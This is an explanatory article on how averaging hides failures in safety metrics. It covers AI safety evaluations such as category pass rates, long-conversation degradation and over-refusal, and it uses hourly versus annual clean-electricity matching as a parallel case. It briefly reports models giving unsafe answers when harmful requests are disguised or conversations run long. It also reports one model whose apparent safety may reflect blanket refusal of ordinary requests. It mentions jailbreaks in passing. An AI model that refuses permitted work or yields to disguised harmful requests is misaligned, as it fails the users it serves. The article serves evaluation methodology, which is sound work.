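# How averaging over time and cases hides failures in AI safety metrics

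## How can an average pass while the system fails?

A safety metric is a number that summarises how often, or how badly, a system does something its makers want to prevent. AI developers publish many of them. Two common ones for language models, the systems behind chatbots, are the attack success rate (the share of adversarial test requests that produce a harmful response) and the refusal rate (the share of requests the model declines). Other examples are uptime for online services and crashes per million miles for driverless cars. Nearly all of these are aggregate metrics, meaning that a single number, usually a mean or a rate, summarises thousands or millions of separate measurements.

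An aggregate metric can meet its target while the system fails badly for some people, at some hours or on some kinds of request. The arithmetic of averages makes this possible even when nobody cheats. It happens in four ways, called here offsetting, dilution, weighting bias and the mix effect.

### What goes into a metric

*Service Level Objectives*, a chapter of Google's handbook on reliable services, separates the indicator, which is the quantity measured, from the objective, which is the threshold it has to meet. In the commitment "fewer than 1% of requests fail", the failure rate is the indicator and 1% is the threshold.

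The unit of analysis is the thing counted. If a chatbot sends twenty messages in a conversation and one of them is dangerous, the failure rate is 5% when counted by message and 100% when counted by conversation. A unit can also be a user, an hour, a mile or a run (one attempt at a task). In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) sent the same prompt up to 100 times and used the single response, rather than the prompt, as the unit.

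The window is the period a metric covers. Google's chapter gives the example of a server that handles 200 requests in each even-numbered second and none in the odd ones. Over a minute, it has the same average load as a server handling a steady 100 requests a second, but its peak load is twice as high.

A slice is a set of cases that share a feature, such as language, product or category of harm. Granularity is how finely a metric is divided by time, kind of case, user or run.

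Published figures often don't fully specify what was averaged. Google advises its engineers to fix the averaging interval and the set of requests included, so that two people quoting the same indicator mean the same thing. *New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a similar ambiguity in AI testing, where common ways of analysing benchmark results may "conflate different notions of system performance".

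### Offsetting

Offsetting happens when a surplus in one case or period cancels a shortfall in another. For example, a test might score each answer from −2 (it clearly helps with something dangerous) to +2 (it is safe and helpful). If a model earns +2 on eight answers and −2 on two, its mean is 1.2, on a scale where +1 counts as "basically safe". Yet one answer in five got the lowest possible score, and the good answers did not help the people who received the bad ones.

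*Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used this scale to test how 13 freely downloadable models respond to teenagers. GLM-4-32B ranked first on four-turn conversations, yet it scored below zero on 60% of the conversations in which the user first builds a relationship with the model and then appeals to loyalty or secrecy. There were only ten of these, so the count of six could easily have been four or eight, but it is still a poor result for the top-ranked model. In the single-message test, all 13 models, including the one that ranked first, scored below zero on more than half of the items about meeting online contacts, unfamiliar groups or adults in person.

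Offsetting works across time as well. When a company buys enough clean electricity to match its total use over a year, the surplus from sunny afternoons offsets the shortfall on dark evenings. In both examples, some cases can do better than they need to, which makes up for others that fall short. A plain failure rate has no such surplus, because the best a request can do is not fail, so failure rates mislead in a different way.

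### Dilution

Suppose that 2% of a system's traffic is in one language, and that the system fails on half of those requests. On everything else it fails 0.1% of the time. The overall failure rate is

(0.02 × 50%) + (0.98 × 0.1%) = 1.098%,

or about 1.1%. A threshold of 2% passes comfortably, while people who write in that language find that every second request goes wrong. This is dilution: successes elsewhere outnumber the failures concentrated in a small slice.

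The general rule is the formula for a weighted mean:

F = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Here F is the overall failure rate, f₁ is the failure rate in the first slice, w₁ is that slice's share of all cases, and so on for the other slices. The shares add up to 1. The overall rate always lies between the lowest and highest slice rates, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) notes, but in the example that only places it between 0.1% and 50%.

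No term in the sum can be negative, which gives a more useful limit. A slice can contribute at most all of the overall failure rate F, so its own failure rate can be at most F divided by its share of the traffic. If F is 1%, a slice with a tenth of the traffic can fail up to 10% of the time, and one with a hundredth can fail every time. An overall threshold therefore gives small groups almost no protection, even though it protects large ones fairly well.

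Averages of quantities can hide failures in the same way. In one of Google's examples, a typical request takes about 50 milliseconds, but 5% of requests take twenty times as long. Those slow requests are the tail, the rare and worst part of the distribution. The tail changed a good deal over a day while the average stayed flat, so an alarm based on the average would not have gone off. Google concludes that "most metrics are better thought of as distributions rather than averages."

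AI safety scores show the effect too. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Labels*, wrote a separate list of safety criteria for each of 3,489 test prompts and defined the unsafe rate as the share of responses that breach at least one criterion without an exemption. Three of the models they tested had similar overall unsafe rates, between 18.6% and 20.9%, but their rates on requests about radiological and nuclear material ranged from 11.6% to 26.0%. Breaking results down into broad categories can still hide such gaps. The three models differed by at most 0.3 percentage points on crime and violence as a whole, but by up to 8.3 points on its animal welfare subcategory.

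An average can also hide serious failures among mild ones, because a failure rate gives every failure the same weight. In the Chinese safety benchmark of *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), illegal activities had the lowest average unsafe rate of seven categories (18.27%) but the highest rate of violations that a reader could readily act on (13.28%).

### Weighting bias

Suppose a service has 100 users. One of them, an automated account, makes 9,901 requests, and all of them succeed. The other 99 users make one request each, and all of those fail. The service's success rate is 99%, even though 99 of its 100 users got nothing. The rate weights each user by their share of the requests, so the automated account accounts for 99% of the result. This is weighting bias, in which the most active users or the most common cases dominate the figure.

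Usage of real services can be nearly as uneven. In *Meaningful Availability*, Hauer, Hoffmann and colleagues (2020) examined a large group of users of Google's office software and found that the most active 1% generated 62% of all events. The share of successful requests tracked how well the service worked for that 1%, and it differed consistently from a measure based on each user's uptime and downtime.

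The bias can make a service look worse as well as better, because a failure can change the number of requests and therefore its own weight in the success rate. At one customer with more than 100,000 users, a handful of people had connected an outside program to their mailboxes. The program couldn't handle large mailboxes and retried without pause, producing bursts of failed requests. The customer's success rate fell, though few people were affected and even they could still read their email. Human users may instead give up during an outage, so the log records fewer failures than it would have if they had kept working as usual.

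Weighting every user equally is also a choice, because it counts someone who depends on a service all day the same as someone who opened it once. The right weighting depends on whose experience the metric is meant to describe.

### The mix effect

Two models are tested on easy and hard requests, but in different proportions.

| | Fails on easy requests | Fails on hard requests | Easy share of its test | Overall failure rate |
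|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1% | 20% | 90% | 2.9% |
| Model B | 0.5% | 15% | 50% | 7.75% |

Model B fails less often than Model A on both easy and hard requests, yet its overall failure rate is more than twice as high, only because half of its test requests were hard, compared with a tenth of A's. B would have failed 1.95% of the time on A's test, and A would have failed 10.5% of the time on B's. A single model can also appear to get worse without changing, because its failure rate rises if its users move on to harder requests.

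In the extreme form, called Simpson's paradox, the overall comparison contradicts the comparison inside every slice. Karl Pearson described it in 1899 and George Udny Yule in 1903, but it is named after a 1951 paper by Simpson. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from early in the Covid-19 pandemic. A larger share of people known to be infected died in Italy than in China, yet within every age group the share was larger in China.

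A reversal can happen only if the two systems are tested on different proportions of easy and hard cases and their ranges of rates overlap. In the table, B's rate on hard requests (15%) is far above A's rate on easy ones (1%), so the mix can determine which system has the better average. Simulations cited in the encyclopedia suggest that full reversals are rare, with a probability of at most about 3% in randomly generated data, although real data are not random in that sense. Smaller distortions need only a difference in mix. In *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), 29.5% of pairs of language models swapped order between science questions and questions on art and sports, so the ranking on a combined test depends partly on how many of each it includes.

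In *Beyond Simpson's Paradox*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 submissions from five AI coding agents, systems that write software and submit it for approval. Project maintainers accepted 53.8% of the submissions that credited a co-author, usually a human, and 79.8% of those that did not, which made human help look harmful. Within four of the five agents, however, co-authored submissions were accepted more often. For GitHub's Copilot, the acceptance rates were 47.4% with a co-author and 6.2% without. One agent, Codex, supplied 64.9% of the data. Its work was usually accepted and almost never credited a co-author, so the pooled comparison was mostly between Codex and the other agents.

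The first split also gave a misleading answer, because the apparent benefit of human help shrank in closer comparisons. When Yu and colleagues compared submissions within the same software project, the advantage for another agent, Devin, fell from 33.5 percentage points to 1.6. Copilot's advantage remained, but its solo submissions were mostly one-step drafts. Among submissions with several steps, its advantage shrank to 4.8 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, although only 38 of these were solo submissions, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

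Sometimes the overall average is a better guide than the averages of its subgroups. Average verbal scores on the SAT, the American college admission test, rose from 501 to 516 between 1992 and 2002, while the average fell within every band of school grades. Schools had become more generous with grades, so the best students in each band moved up into the next. This lowered the average of the band they left, even if no student did worse. Deciding whether to split an average therefore takes some knowledge of what causes what, as well as the numbers. Sorting chatbot conversations by length can mislead in the same way, because the model's own behaviour affects how long they last.

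Researchers also use the name "Simpson's paradox" loosely. For example, *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) reports on training meant to reduce one kind of bias in language models. The pooled results showed no side effects on other kinds of bias, but results in ambiguous contexts alone worsened significantly for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability. The paper applies the name to this result, but harm confined to one type of context is closer to dilution or offsetting, because a true reversal has to appear in every slice.

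### Time, cases and the wrong test

Averaging over time and averaging over cases need different remedies. Hauer and colleagues contrast a service that works poorly for ten seconds at the top of every hour with one that works poorly for six hours, once a quarter, at the busiest time. Over a 90-day quarter, both add up to six hours. The first is a nuisance that users can fix by retrying, while the second disrupts most of a working day. Measuring each hour separately would distinguish the two, but breaking the quarterly figure down by language or product might not. If a system instead fails the same 2% of its users every minute of the day, its failure rate is the same in every time window, and only a breakdown by user exposes the problem.

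Neither remedy helps when the test measures the wrong thing. Li and colleagues found that one model, GPT-OSS-120B, had low unsafe rates throughout, but its usefulness scores were mostly below 1.5 out of 3. They suspect that some of its apparent safety is blanket refusal. Breaking its unsafe rate into finer categories would produce more low numbers with the same flaw. A test can also omit the cases that matter, which gives them a weight of zero. When the same researchers hid harmful requests inside ordinary-looking writing tasks, all 11 models in their main comparison had unsafe rates 1.9 to 8.4 times as high as on the more conventional part of the test. Breaking down the results from the conventional part could not have revealed this increase. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies, describes it as a shared problem of the field that safety metrics can improve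 while the property they stand for remains uncertain.

### When a mean or a total is the right summary

An average is enough when only the total matters. If a company owes a fixed refund for each failed request, a 1.1% failure rate over a million requests means about 11,000 refunds, and the bill is the same whoever receives them. As Hauer and colleagues point out, a plain success rate also describes a service accurately when failures are purely random, because then only luck makes one group of users worse off than another.

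Checking totals also guards against focusing too much on the worst slice. If the small slice in the earlier example, still 2% of traffic, failed 5% of the time and everything else failed 1% of the time, the slice would fail five times as often as the rest but contribute only 0.1 percentage points to an overall failure rate of 1.08%. Fixing the slice completely would still leave about 90% of the failures.

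## How can electricity be 100% clean over a year but not hour by hour?

When a company says it runs on 100% renewable electricity, it usually means that it bought at least as much renewable electricity over the year as it used. This is called annual or volumetric matching. Hourly matching makes the same comparison for each hour separately and gives no credit for a surplus. Companies, researchers and standard-setters disagree about which should count. The dispute is useful for studying granularity because models of the power grid can estimate how each rule changes emissions as well as the score.

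### From certificates to a percentage

Electricity from every plant on a grid mixes, so buyers can't trace their power to a particular wind farm and rely on certificates instead. An energy attribute certificate records that a plant generated one megawatt-hour (MWh) of clean electricity, and the company that uses up the certificate may claim that megawatt-hour as its own. Some companies get certificates through a power purchase agreement, a long-term contract with a wind or solar project. Others buy them "unbundled", without the electricity. Under annual matching, a certificate from a June afternoon can cover electricity used on a December night. Newer "granular" certificates also record the hour of generation. Google began using them for its clean-energy claims in 2025, according to Trellis, a news site that covers corporate sustainability.

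Suppose a data centre draws a constant 100 megawatts (MW). Its owner buys the output of a solar farm that delivers 300 MW for eight hours a day and nothing for the other sixteen.

| | Eight sunny hours | Other sixteen hours | Whole day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity used | 800 MWh | 1,600 MWh | 2,400 MWh |
| Solar power bought | 2,400 MWh | 0 | 2,400 MWh |
| Solar power that counts hour by hour | 800 MWh | 0 | 800 MWh |

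Over the day, purchases equal consumption, so the data centre scores 100%. If every day is the same, it scores 100% over the year too. Hour by hour, it scores 800 ÷ 2,400, or 33%. In general, if D is the electricity used in an hour and C is the clean electricity bought for that hour,

annual score = (sum of C) ÷ (sum of D)

hourly score = (sum of the smaller of C and D in each hour) ÷ (sum of D)

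Taking the smaller of the two numbers means that electricity bought beyond an hour's consumption isn't counted, so it can't offset a shortfall in another hour. Doubling the solar purchase to 600 MW would raise the annual score to 200% but leave the hourly score at 33%. To reach 100% hour by hour, the owner would need either a supplier that generates after dark or a battery that saves the 1,600 MWh surplus for the night, plus some extra solar power to cover the battery's losses.

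A certificate can match the hour when the buyer used electricity but still come from a grid that is not connected to the buyer's. Deliverability is the requirement that the power could plausibly have reached the place where the buyer used it.

Google publishes both yearly and hour-by-hour figures for clean electricity. Its chief sustainability officer, Brandt (2026), reported in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* that the company had matched 100% of its electricity with renewable purchases for the ninth year in a row. S&P Global's *Google's search for power sustainability is yielding results, but AI slows progress* (2026) gives the carbon-free share of electricity for Google's data centres, which the company calculates by the hour.

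| Google in 2025 | Share |
|---|---|
| Annual matching with renewable purchases, all electricity | 100% |
| Hourly carbon-free share, all data centres | 65% |
| Hourly carbon-free share, data centres in Asia-Pacific | 13% |

The annual figure also covers offices and counts only renewable sources, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Even so, the hourly figure shows a change that the annual one doesn't. It fell from 66% to 65% in a year when the data centres' electricity use grew by 38.4%, while the annual figure stayed at 100%. But the hourly figure is still an average across regions, so it can hide large regional differences, such as the 13% in Asia-Pacific.

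### Why the hour matters

Carbon dioxide accumulates in the atmosphere, so a tonne emitted at midnight does the same damage as a tonne emitted at noon. That is not true of the pollutants for which air-quality standards set short-term limits. The hour when electricity is used matters only because different power plants run at different times.

In the example, the data centre draws 1,600 MWh from the grid outside the sunny hours. If this power comes from gas plants that emit 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh, it causes 640 tonnes of emissions. During the sunny hours, the solar farm sends the grid 1,600 MWh more than the data centre uses. If gas plants burn less fuel as a result, the surplus avoids 640 tonnes of emissions, and the annual claim fairly describes the effect on the climate. If the surplus only replaces other solar power, it avoids no emissions. The accounting rules behind annual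 claims don't require anyone to check which happened.

### Testing the assumption on a model grid

Checking this would mean comparing the world with one in which the company had bought nothing. Xu, Ricks and colleagues made that comparison with a computer model called GenX in *System-level Impacts of Voluntary Carbon-free Electricity Procurement Strategies*, a 2023 working paper that the journal *Joule* published in January 2024. GenX searches for the cheapest way to meet electricity demand in a future year, including which plants, batteries and long-distance power lines to build or retire and how to run them each hour.

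The researchers modelled the western United States in 2030 as six zones. They assumed that 10% or 25% of commercial and industrial customers, in either California or Wyoming and Colorado, joined a voluntary clean-power scheme. These buyers had to contract with new plants in their own region and match their electricity use either annually or hourly, with hourly targets from 84% to 100%. To find the effect per MWh, the researchers compared each model run with an otherwise identical run without voluntary buying, then divided the difference in total emissions by the buyers' electricity use. As a benchmark, they also removed the buyers' demand from the grid, which shows how large a reduction buyers would need to achieve for "zero emissions".

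| | Annual matching | 100% hourly matching | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions cut in California, tonnes per MWh | zero or negligible | more than 0.25 | about 0.25 |
| Emissions cut in Wyoming and Colorado, tonnes per MWh | zero or negligible | 0.2 or more | above 0.4 |
| Extra cost in California, per MWh | $0 to $4 | up to $27 | |
| Extra cost in Wyoming and Colorado, per MWh | $0 | $6 to $15 | |

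The $27 premium is large relative to a wholesale cost of about $34 per MWh. But hourly matching often cost less than annual matching per tonne of carbon dioxide avoided. In the California runs with 25% participation, annual matching avoided little carbon dioxide and cost $180 a tonne, while full hourly matching cost $70 to $80 a tonne.

Annual matching did so little because buyers with an annual target chose whatever was cheapest, mostly solar power in California and wind in Wyoming and Colorado. Solar farms in one region generate at about the same time, so a large purchase lowered midday prices and made similar projects less profitable for other developers, who built fewer of them. Total clean generation hardly changed, and the coal and gas plants kept running. The zero cost premium fits this explanation, since projects that need no extra money from a buyer would probably have been built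 anyway.

Annual purchases mattered when wind and solar power cost more than fossil power, because a corporate buyer could get a project built that would otherwise have failed, as Princeton Engineering's *Buyer beware* explains. Xu and colleagues assumed the subsidies of the 2022 Inflation Reduction Act, which made clean power cheap enough for its supply to exceed what state mandates required. If wind and solar power lost their cost advantage, annual purchases could matter again.

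Under an hourly target, buyers must find clean power for windless nights, when coal or gas plants would normally supply the electricity. In the model, buyers paid for batteries. As the target approached 100%, they also paid for long-duration storage or gas plants with carbon capture, neither of which was built in the runs without voluntary buyers.

### Finer measurement was not enough by itself

Xu and colleagues also tested emissions matching, an approach that Amazon and Meta have backed. For each hour, it estimates how much emissions would change if demand rose slightly. The buyer adds emissions at that rate for the power it uses and subtracts them at the same rate for the clean power it buys. Like hourly matching, this method uses hourly data, but it still lets clean power bought in one hour offset emissions from another. In the model, emissions matching did almost as little for the climate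 as annual matching, and for the same reason. Buyers chose cheap solar or wind power that displaced other projects of the same kind.

Hourly matching also had a loophole. When the researchers allowed unlimited sales of surplus power, buyers in Wyoming and Colorado contracted for more than five times as much generation as they needed, nearly all of it wind, so even a light wind covered their demand. They sold the rest to the grid, where it displaced other wind power, and the emissions benefit almost disappeared. The researchers call this "skimming the bottom" of the wind supply. In their main runs, they prevented it by capping surplus sales, at 20% of the buyers' yearly demand when the target was 100%. Skimming also became harder as more buyers joined, because the local market could absorb less surplus from each.

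The cost estimates are probably too low for a single company. The simulated buyers pooled their purchases and foresaw demand and weather perfectly, and the model ignored bottlenecks in the power lines within each zone. Google, which has a long-standing goal of hourly matching, helped fund the work, but the researchers say they kept full editorial independence.

### Where annual matching works

Annual matching does poorly in these results because there is no binding mandate, meaning a legal minimum for clean electricity that is higher than the market would reach by itself. The reference grid for 2030 was already 74% carbon-free. When Xu and colleagues required 80%, voluntary purchases were added to the legal minimum, so other developers could no longer build less in response. Annual matching then cut emissions for $1 to $3 per MWh, or $10 to $40 a tonne. Hourly matching still cut more, but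 at $20 to $100 a tonne. Buyers can't easily rely on a mandate to make annual matching work, because they can't directly observe whether it is binding, and it may stop binding during a contract that lasts many years.

Giovanniello and Mallapragada (2026), in *Emissions and cost tradeoffs of time-matched clean electricity procurement*, reached a similar conclusion for Texas. They modelled a plant that makes hydrogen by splitting water and needs about 1,000 MW of power. The plant adds new demand, which its clean-power purchases have to offset. They used nine years of weather, whereas earlier studies of this kind had generally used one, as Xu and colleagues did with 2012.

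Under annual matching, emissions depended heavily on the weather year. They ranged from about zero to 14 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of hydrogen, compared with roughly 10 tonnes for hydrogen made from natural gas without carbon capture. In six of the nine years they were near zero or negative, so a researcher who used only one of those years could have concluded that annual matching works. Emissions were high when solar power dominated the purchases, because gas plants then supplied the hydrogen plant at night. Under hourly matching, total grid emissions fell in every weather year.

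When the researchers designed the project for all nine years at once, the hydrogen cost 35% more with hourly matching than with annual matching. Lowering the hourly target from 100% to 80% cut the cost by 6.8%, but the hydrogen plant then had almost no net effect on emissions instead of reducing them. When a binding renewable mandate covered everyone else's electricity, annual matching resulted in emissions similar to those under hourly matching, at a lower cost.

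Under hourly matching, designs based on one year of weather also often failed in other years. The researchers tested each of the nine single-year designs on ten further weather years, and in 48 of the 90 tests the design missed its hourly target at some point. In the worst case it fell short in 744 hours, about a month in total. The design based on all nine years met its target throughout all ten further years.

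The two studies suggest that annual matching is a reasonable metric where a separate rule keeps other clean generation from shrinking, but unreliable elsewhere. Hourly matching depends less on other policies, but it costs more and still needs a limit on surplus sales.

### The fight over the accounting rules

Most companies calculate their emissions with standards from the Greenhouse Gas Protocol. Its Scope 2 rules cover purchased electricity, steam, heating and cooling. Under the current version, from 2015, companies report a location-based figure, which uses the average emissions of the local grid. Those with contracts or certificates also report a market-based figure, which reflects what they bought. Certificates need only match consumption "as close as possible" in time, and most buyers have matched them to their annual consumption.

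The proposed revision would require hourly matching and deliverability in the market-based figure. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) describes several ways to soften the change. Organisations below a size threshold could continue with annual matching, and the Protocol expected these exemptions to cover most organisations. Companies without hourly meter readings could estimate their usage from standard load profiles. A legacy clause would protect existing contracts, and the rules would take effect in stages.

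The consultation ran from 20 October 2025 to 31 January 2026 and drew nearly 1,100 responses from 56 countries. According to GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Summary* (2026), 909 respondents rated the hourly requirement from 1 to 5. About 70% gave it a 1 or 2, meaning no or low support, and 22% gave it a 4 or 5.

That 70% is also an aggregate metric, so it can suffer from weighting bias. Companies and industry groups gave more than half of the ratings, and 82% of each opposed the requirement. Among everyone else, opposition was about 56%. Non-profit groups and academics leaned slightly in favour, and 17 of the 21 data and software providers supported the proposal. Many respondents had money at stake, since some would have to pay for hourly data and others could sell it. Tim Mohin of the GHG Protocol told Trellis that the "plurality of the respondents want a more rigorous standard".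 This is compatible with the 70%, since a respondent may want stricter rules but reject this one.

Of those who rated the proposal 1 or 2, 87% worried that an hourly requirement would discourage companies from buying clean energy voluntarily, the most common objection, and 86% cited the burden of data and audits. Some respondents pointed to papers on how the market could contract, by WattTime, a non-profit that supplies data on grid emissions, and the research group RMI. A company that cannot reach 100% under the new rule might stop buying clean power, or replace long-term contracts with unbundled certificates. Registries in many African and Asian countries cannot yet issue hourly certificates, so some buyers might have nothing suitable to buy.

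These are predictions, many of them from companies that would bear the cost, but the mechanism is plausible. Xu and colleagues could not test it because they fixed the number of buyers in advance. The effect of buyers leaving depends on how much their annual matching was reducing emissions. Suppose that annual matching cuts emissions by 0.05 tonnes per MWh and hourly matching by 0.25. Hourly matching then cuts total emissions more as long as buyers representing more than a fifth of the original demand stay. If annual matching doesn't cut emissions, as in most of the Princeton runs, emissions don't rise when those buyers leave. With a binding mandate, annual purchases cut emissions more, so far fewer departures could cancel the gain from hourly matching.

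The Protocol is considering two metrics in response. Minutes from GHG Protocol's *Independent Standard Board* (2026) describe the disagreement as between two theories of how corporate purchases help. In the "Three Pillars" theory, purchases drive new clean capacity only if they match the time and place of consumption and come from additional sources. In the "Market Expansion" theory, simple annual rules attract more buyers, which brings more money to renewable energy. At a meeting on 14 July 2026, a straw poll showed strong support for developing a separate metric for each theory, with different requirements and permitted claims. The board made no formal decision and left open whether companies would have to report both.

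GHG Protocol (2026) plans another consultation on the new rules in the second quarter of 2027 and a final standard, written jointly with the International Organization for Standardization, in the last quarter of 2028. *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate '100% renewable' tariffs* (Wright, 2026) reported in November on a separate rule from the Science Based Targets initiative, which assesses companies' climate targets. It will require major energy users to disclose how closely their consumption matches renewable generation hour by hour, but disclosure alone does not make companies close the gap.

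### What carries over to AI metrics

Offsetting can be physically justified for electricity. If surplus power at noon keeps a coal or gas plant from running, the carbon dioxide saved makes up for the same amount emitted at midnight. A safe AI answer does not undo a harmful one, so the case against offsetting is stronger for AI.

The Princeton team's use of a comparison case is worth copying, because a large total may consist of things that would have happened anyway. Suppose a developer adds a filter to its chatbot and reports that it blocked 10,000 dangerous requests. If the model would have refused 9,900 of them without the filter, the filter prevented at most 100 harmful answers. Breaking the 10,000 down by hour or topic would not reveal this, so the developer would have to run the same requests with the filter off.

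Participation is also a concern for AI while developers can choose what to publish. A company that reports its results for each kind of request can look worse than a rival that reports only an average, so it has a reason to withhold the breakdown. Publishing both the average and the finer figures, as Google does for electricity, at least lets readers see the difference, but a developer has to be willing to do it first or a rule has to require it.

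A year is easier to divide up than a set of chatbot requests, because its 8,760 hours (8,784 in a leap year) cover all of it and have agreed boundaries. A question about medication doses might belong under health, self-harm or drugs, and the developer's choice can change which category has the worst score.

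## What does an overall safety score hide about categories, languages and long conversations?

To score a language model for safety, testers write or collect prompts and sort them into categories such as hate, self-harm or illegal activity. They send each prompt to the model and grade the response as acceptable or not, using a human reviewer, a list of key phrases, a small trained classifier or another language model with written instructions. The share of acceptable responses in a category is its pass rate. An overall score is either the average of the category pass rates or the share of acceptable responses across all categories.

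Averaging over responses can give a very different score from averaging over categories. If a model passes 950 of 1,000 prompts about hate and 50 of 100 about self-harm, its pass rate is 91% over all 1,100 responses but 72.5% as the mean of the two categories. The first method weights each category by its number of prompts, which may only reflect how easy the prompts were to write, while the second weights all categories equally, however rare or serious the harm.

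### Two new categories in OpenAI's tests

OpenAI reports pass rates by category in its system cards, the safety documents that accompany its models. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the 15 August and 3 October 2025 versions of ChatGPT's default model. A language model graded the responses and passed those that contained nothing OpenAI's policies forbid.

| Category | August model | October model |
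|---|---|---|
| Non-violent hate | 0.800 | 0.853 |
| Personal data | 0.876 | 0.908 |
| Threatening harassment | 0.653 | 0.706 |
| Sexual exploitation | 0.785 | 0.910 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.906 | 0.959 |
| Extremism | 0.933 | 0.925 |
| Threatening hate | 0.780 | 0.791 |
| Non-violent illegal activity | 0.720 | 0.800 |
| Violent illegal activity | 0.782 | 0.834 |
| Self-harm, stated intent | 0.874 | 0.933 |
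| Self-harm, instructions | 0.805 | 0.890 |
| *Mean of these 11* | *0.81* | *0.86* |
| Emotional reliance (new) | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| Mental health (new) | 0.273 | 0.926 |
| *Mean of all 13* | *0.75* | *0.88* |

The addendum gives no overall average. The means in the table are plain averages of its category scores.

When the August model launched, OpenAI had tests for only the first 11 categories. It later built tests for emotional reliance (unhealthy attachment to the chatbot) and mental health (signs of delusions, psychosis or mania), and ran both on the August model. Adding these two results lowers the same model's mean from 0.81 to 0.75.

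Nearly three-quarters of the responses in one category broke the rules, yet the mean fell by only six points. With 13 equally weighted categories, a single category cannot move the mean by more than 7.7 points. A developer that required a mean of 0.92 could meet the target with 12 perfect categories and one in which every response failed.

The choice of categories also affects how large the October improvement looks. The mean rises by about 5 points across the original 11 categories but by 13 points across all 13, because the two new categories account for about two-thirds of the total gain. But the extremism score fell slightly, and the October model still failed 29% of the harassment prompts.

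OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well, which partly explains the low first scores. It warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic, so the 0.273 doesn't mean that ChatGPT mishandled three in four ordinary conversations about mental health.

Tests of similar subjects can also differ greatly in difficulty. The October model scored 0.853 on non-violent hate in text, but 0.990 on hate in a separate test combining text and images. It scored 0.800 on non-violent illegal activity, but 0.957 on non-violent crime when the testers added a known jailbreak, wording meant to get round a model's refusals. The model probably scored higher with the jailbreak because that test contained easier requests. Including all ten scores from the image and jailbreak tests would raise the August model's mean from 0.75 to 0.84, so 0.81, 0.75 and 0.84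 are all correct averages for the same model.

### Counting people or messages

Some of these categories would barely affect an average weighted by real traffic. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how common three kinds of risk are among users and among messages.

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
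| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

For psychosis and mania, the share of users is about seven times the share of messages. One flagged message is enough to count a user, but the same person may send many others about homework or recipes. The two shares are related as follows:

share of messages = share of users × share of their messages that show signs × their message volume relative to the average user

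If people with possible signs of psychosis or mania send as many messages each as other users, about one in seven of their messages shows such signs, or about one in 14 if they send twice as many. These figures are rough because, from rounding alone, the true ratio of users to messages could be anywhere from about 4 to 15.

The suicide estimates are harder to compare because their definitions differ. The user figure covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. If both used the narrower definition, the message share would be smaller and the gap wider. OpenAI also cautions that these conversations are so rare that small changes in measurement can change the estimates considerably.

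Among 100 million weekly users, 0.07% is 70,000 people. Yet even if the model failed on every message that showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, the failure rate over all messages would rise by at most 0.01 percentage points. The 13-category mean gives mental health a weight of 7.7%, hundreds of times its share of messages. The mean therefore describes ordinary use poorly, but it is far more sensitive than the overall rate to a serious failure in this category.

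### Later in the conversation

A test of single messages measures only the model's first reply. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards were more reliable in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but give an answer that breaks its rules many messages later.

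Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of its first 20 replies in a conversation and on 2% of its later ones. Out of 1,000 conversations, 950 have four replies each and the other 50 have 60 each. If failures are independent, the same behaviour yields four quite different failure rates.

| What the tester counts | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| First replies only | 0.1% |
| All replies | 0.7% |
| Conversations with at least one failure | 3.2% |
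| Long conversations with at least one failure | 56% |

Counting whole conversations helps, but short ones still dilute the result. Here the failures become obvious only when the tester separates conversations by length. Part of the difference between short and long conversations may come from who has the long ones and what they discuss. Testers can isolate the effect of length by sending the same request early and late in otherwise similar conversations.

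OpenAI later built tests from long conversations and reported in October 2025 that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability" on a set chosen for its high likelihood of failure. The risk to a user depends on whether that figure counts conversations or replies. If 95% of conversations are safe throughout, one in 20 contains a failure. If 95% of replies are safe and failures are independent, a conversation with 20 risky moments has a 64% chance of at least one failure.

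OpenAI next reported relative improvements. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training for cases in which earlier messages change the meaning of a later request. It reports that in long conversations, "safe-response performance" improved by 50% on suicide and self-harm and by 16% on harm to others. It doesn't give the starting rates, but if a 50% improvement means that the share of safe responses became one and a half times as large, the earlier share was at most 67%, since the new one cannot exceed 100%. At least a third of the responses in that test would then have fallen short before the update. The 95% from October came from different tests and models, so the results don't contradict each other, but either figure would be of little use for predicting the result on the other test.

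Warning signs can also be spread over several conversations, so scoring each conversation separately can miss them. OpenAI now has a model write short "safety summaries" of earlier warning signs, which ChatGPT can use in a later conversation. In tests spanning several conversations, the share of safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

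The summaries scored an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations. If the scale starts at 1, the average could be that high even if nearly one in six evaluations gave the lowest score. The results probably aren't that extreme, but the share of seriously wrong summaries would be more useful than the average score.

### A low harm rate in a language the model barely understands

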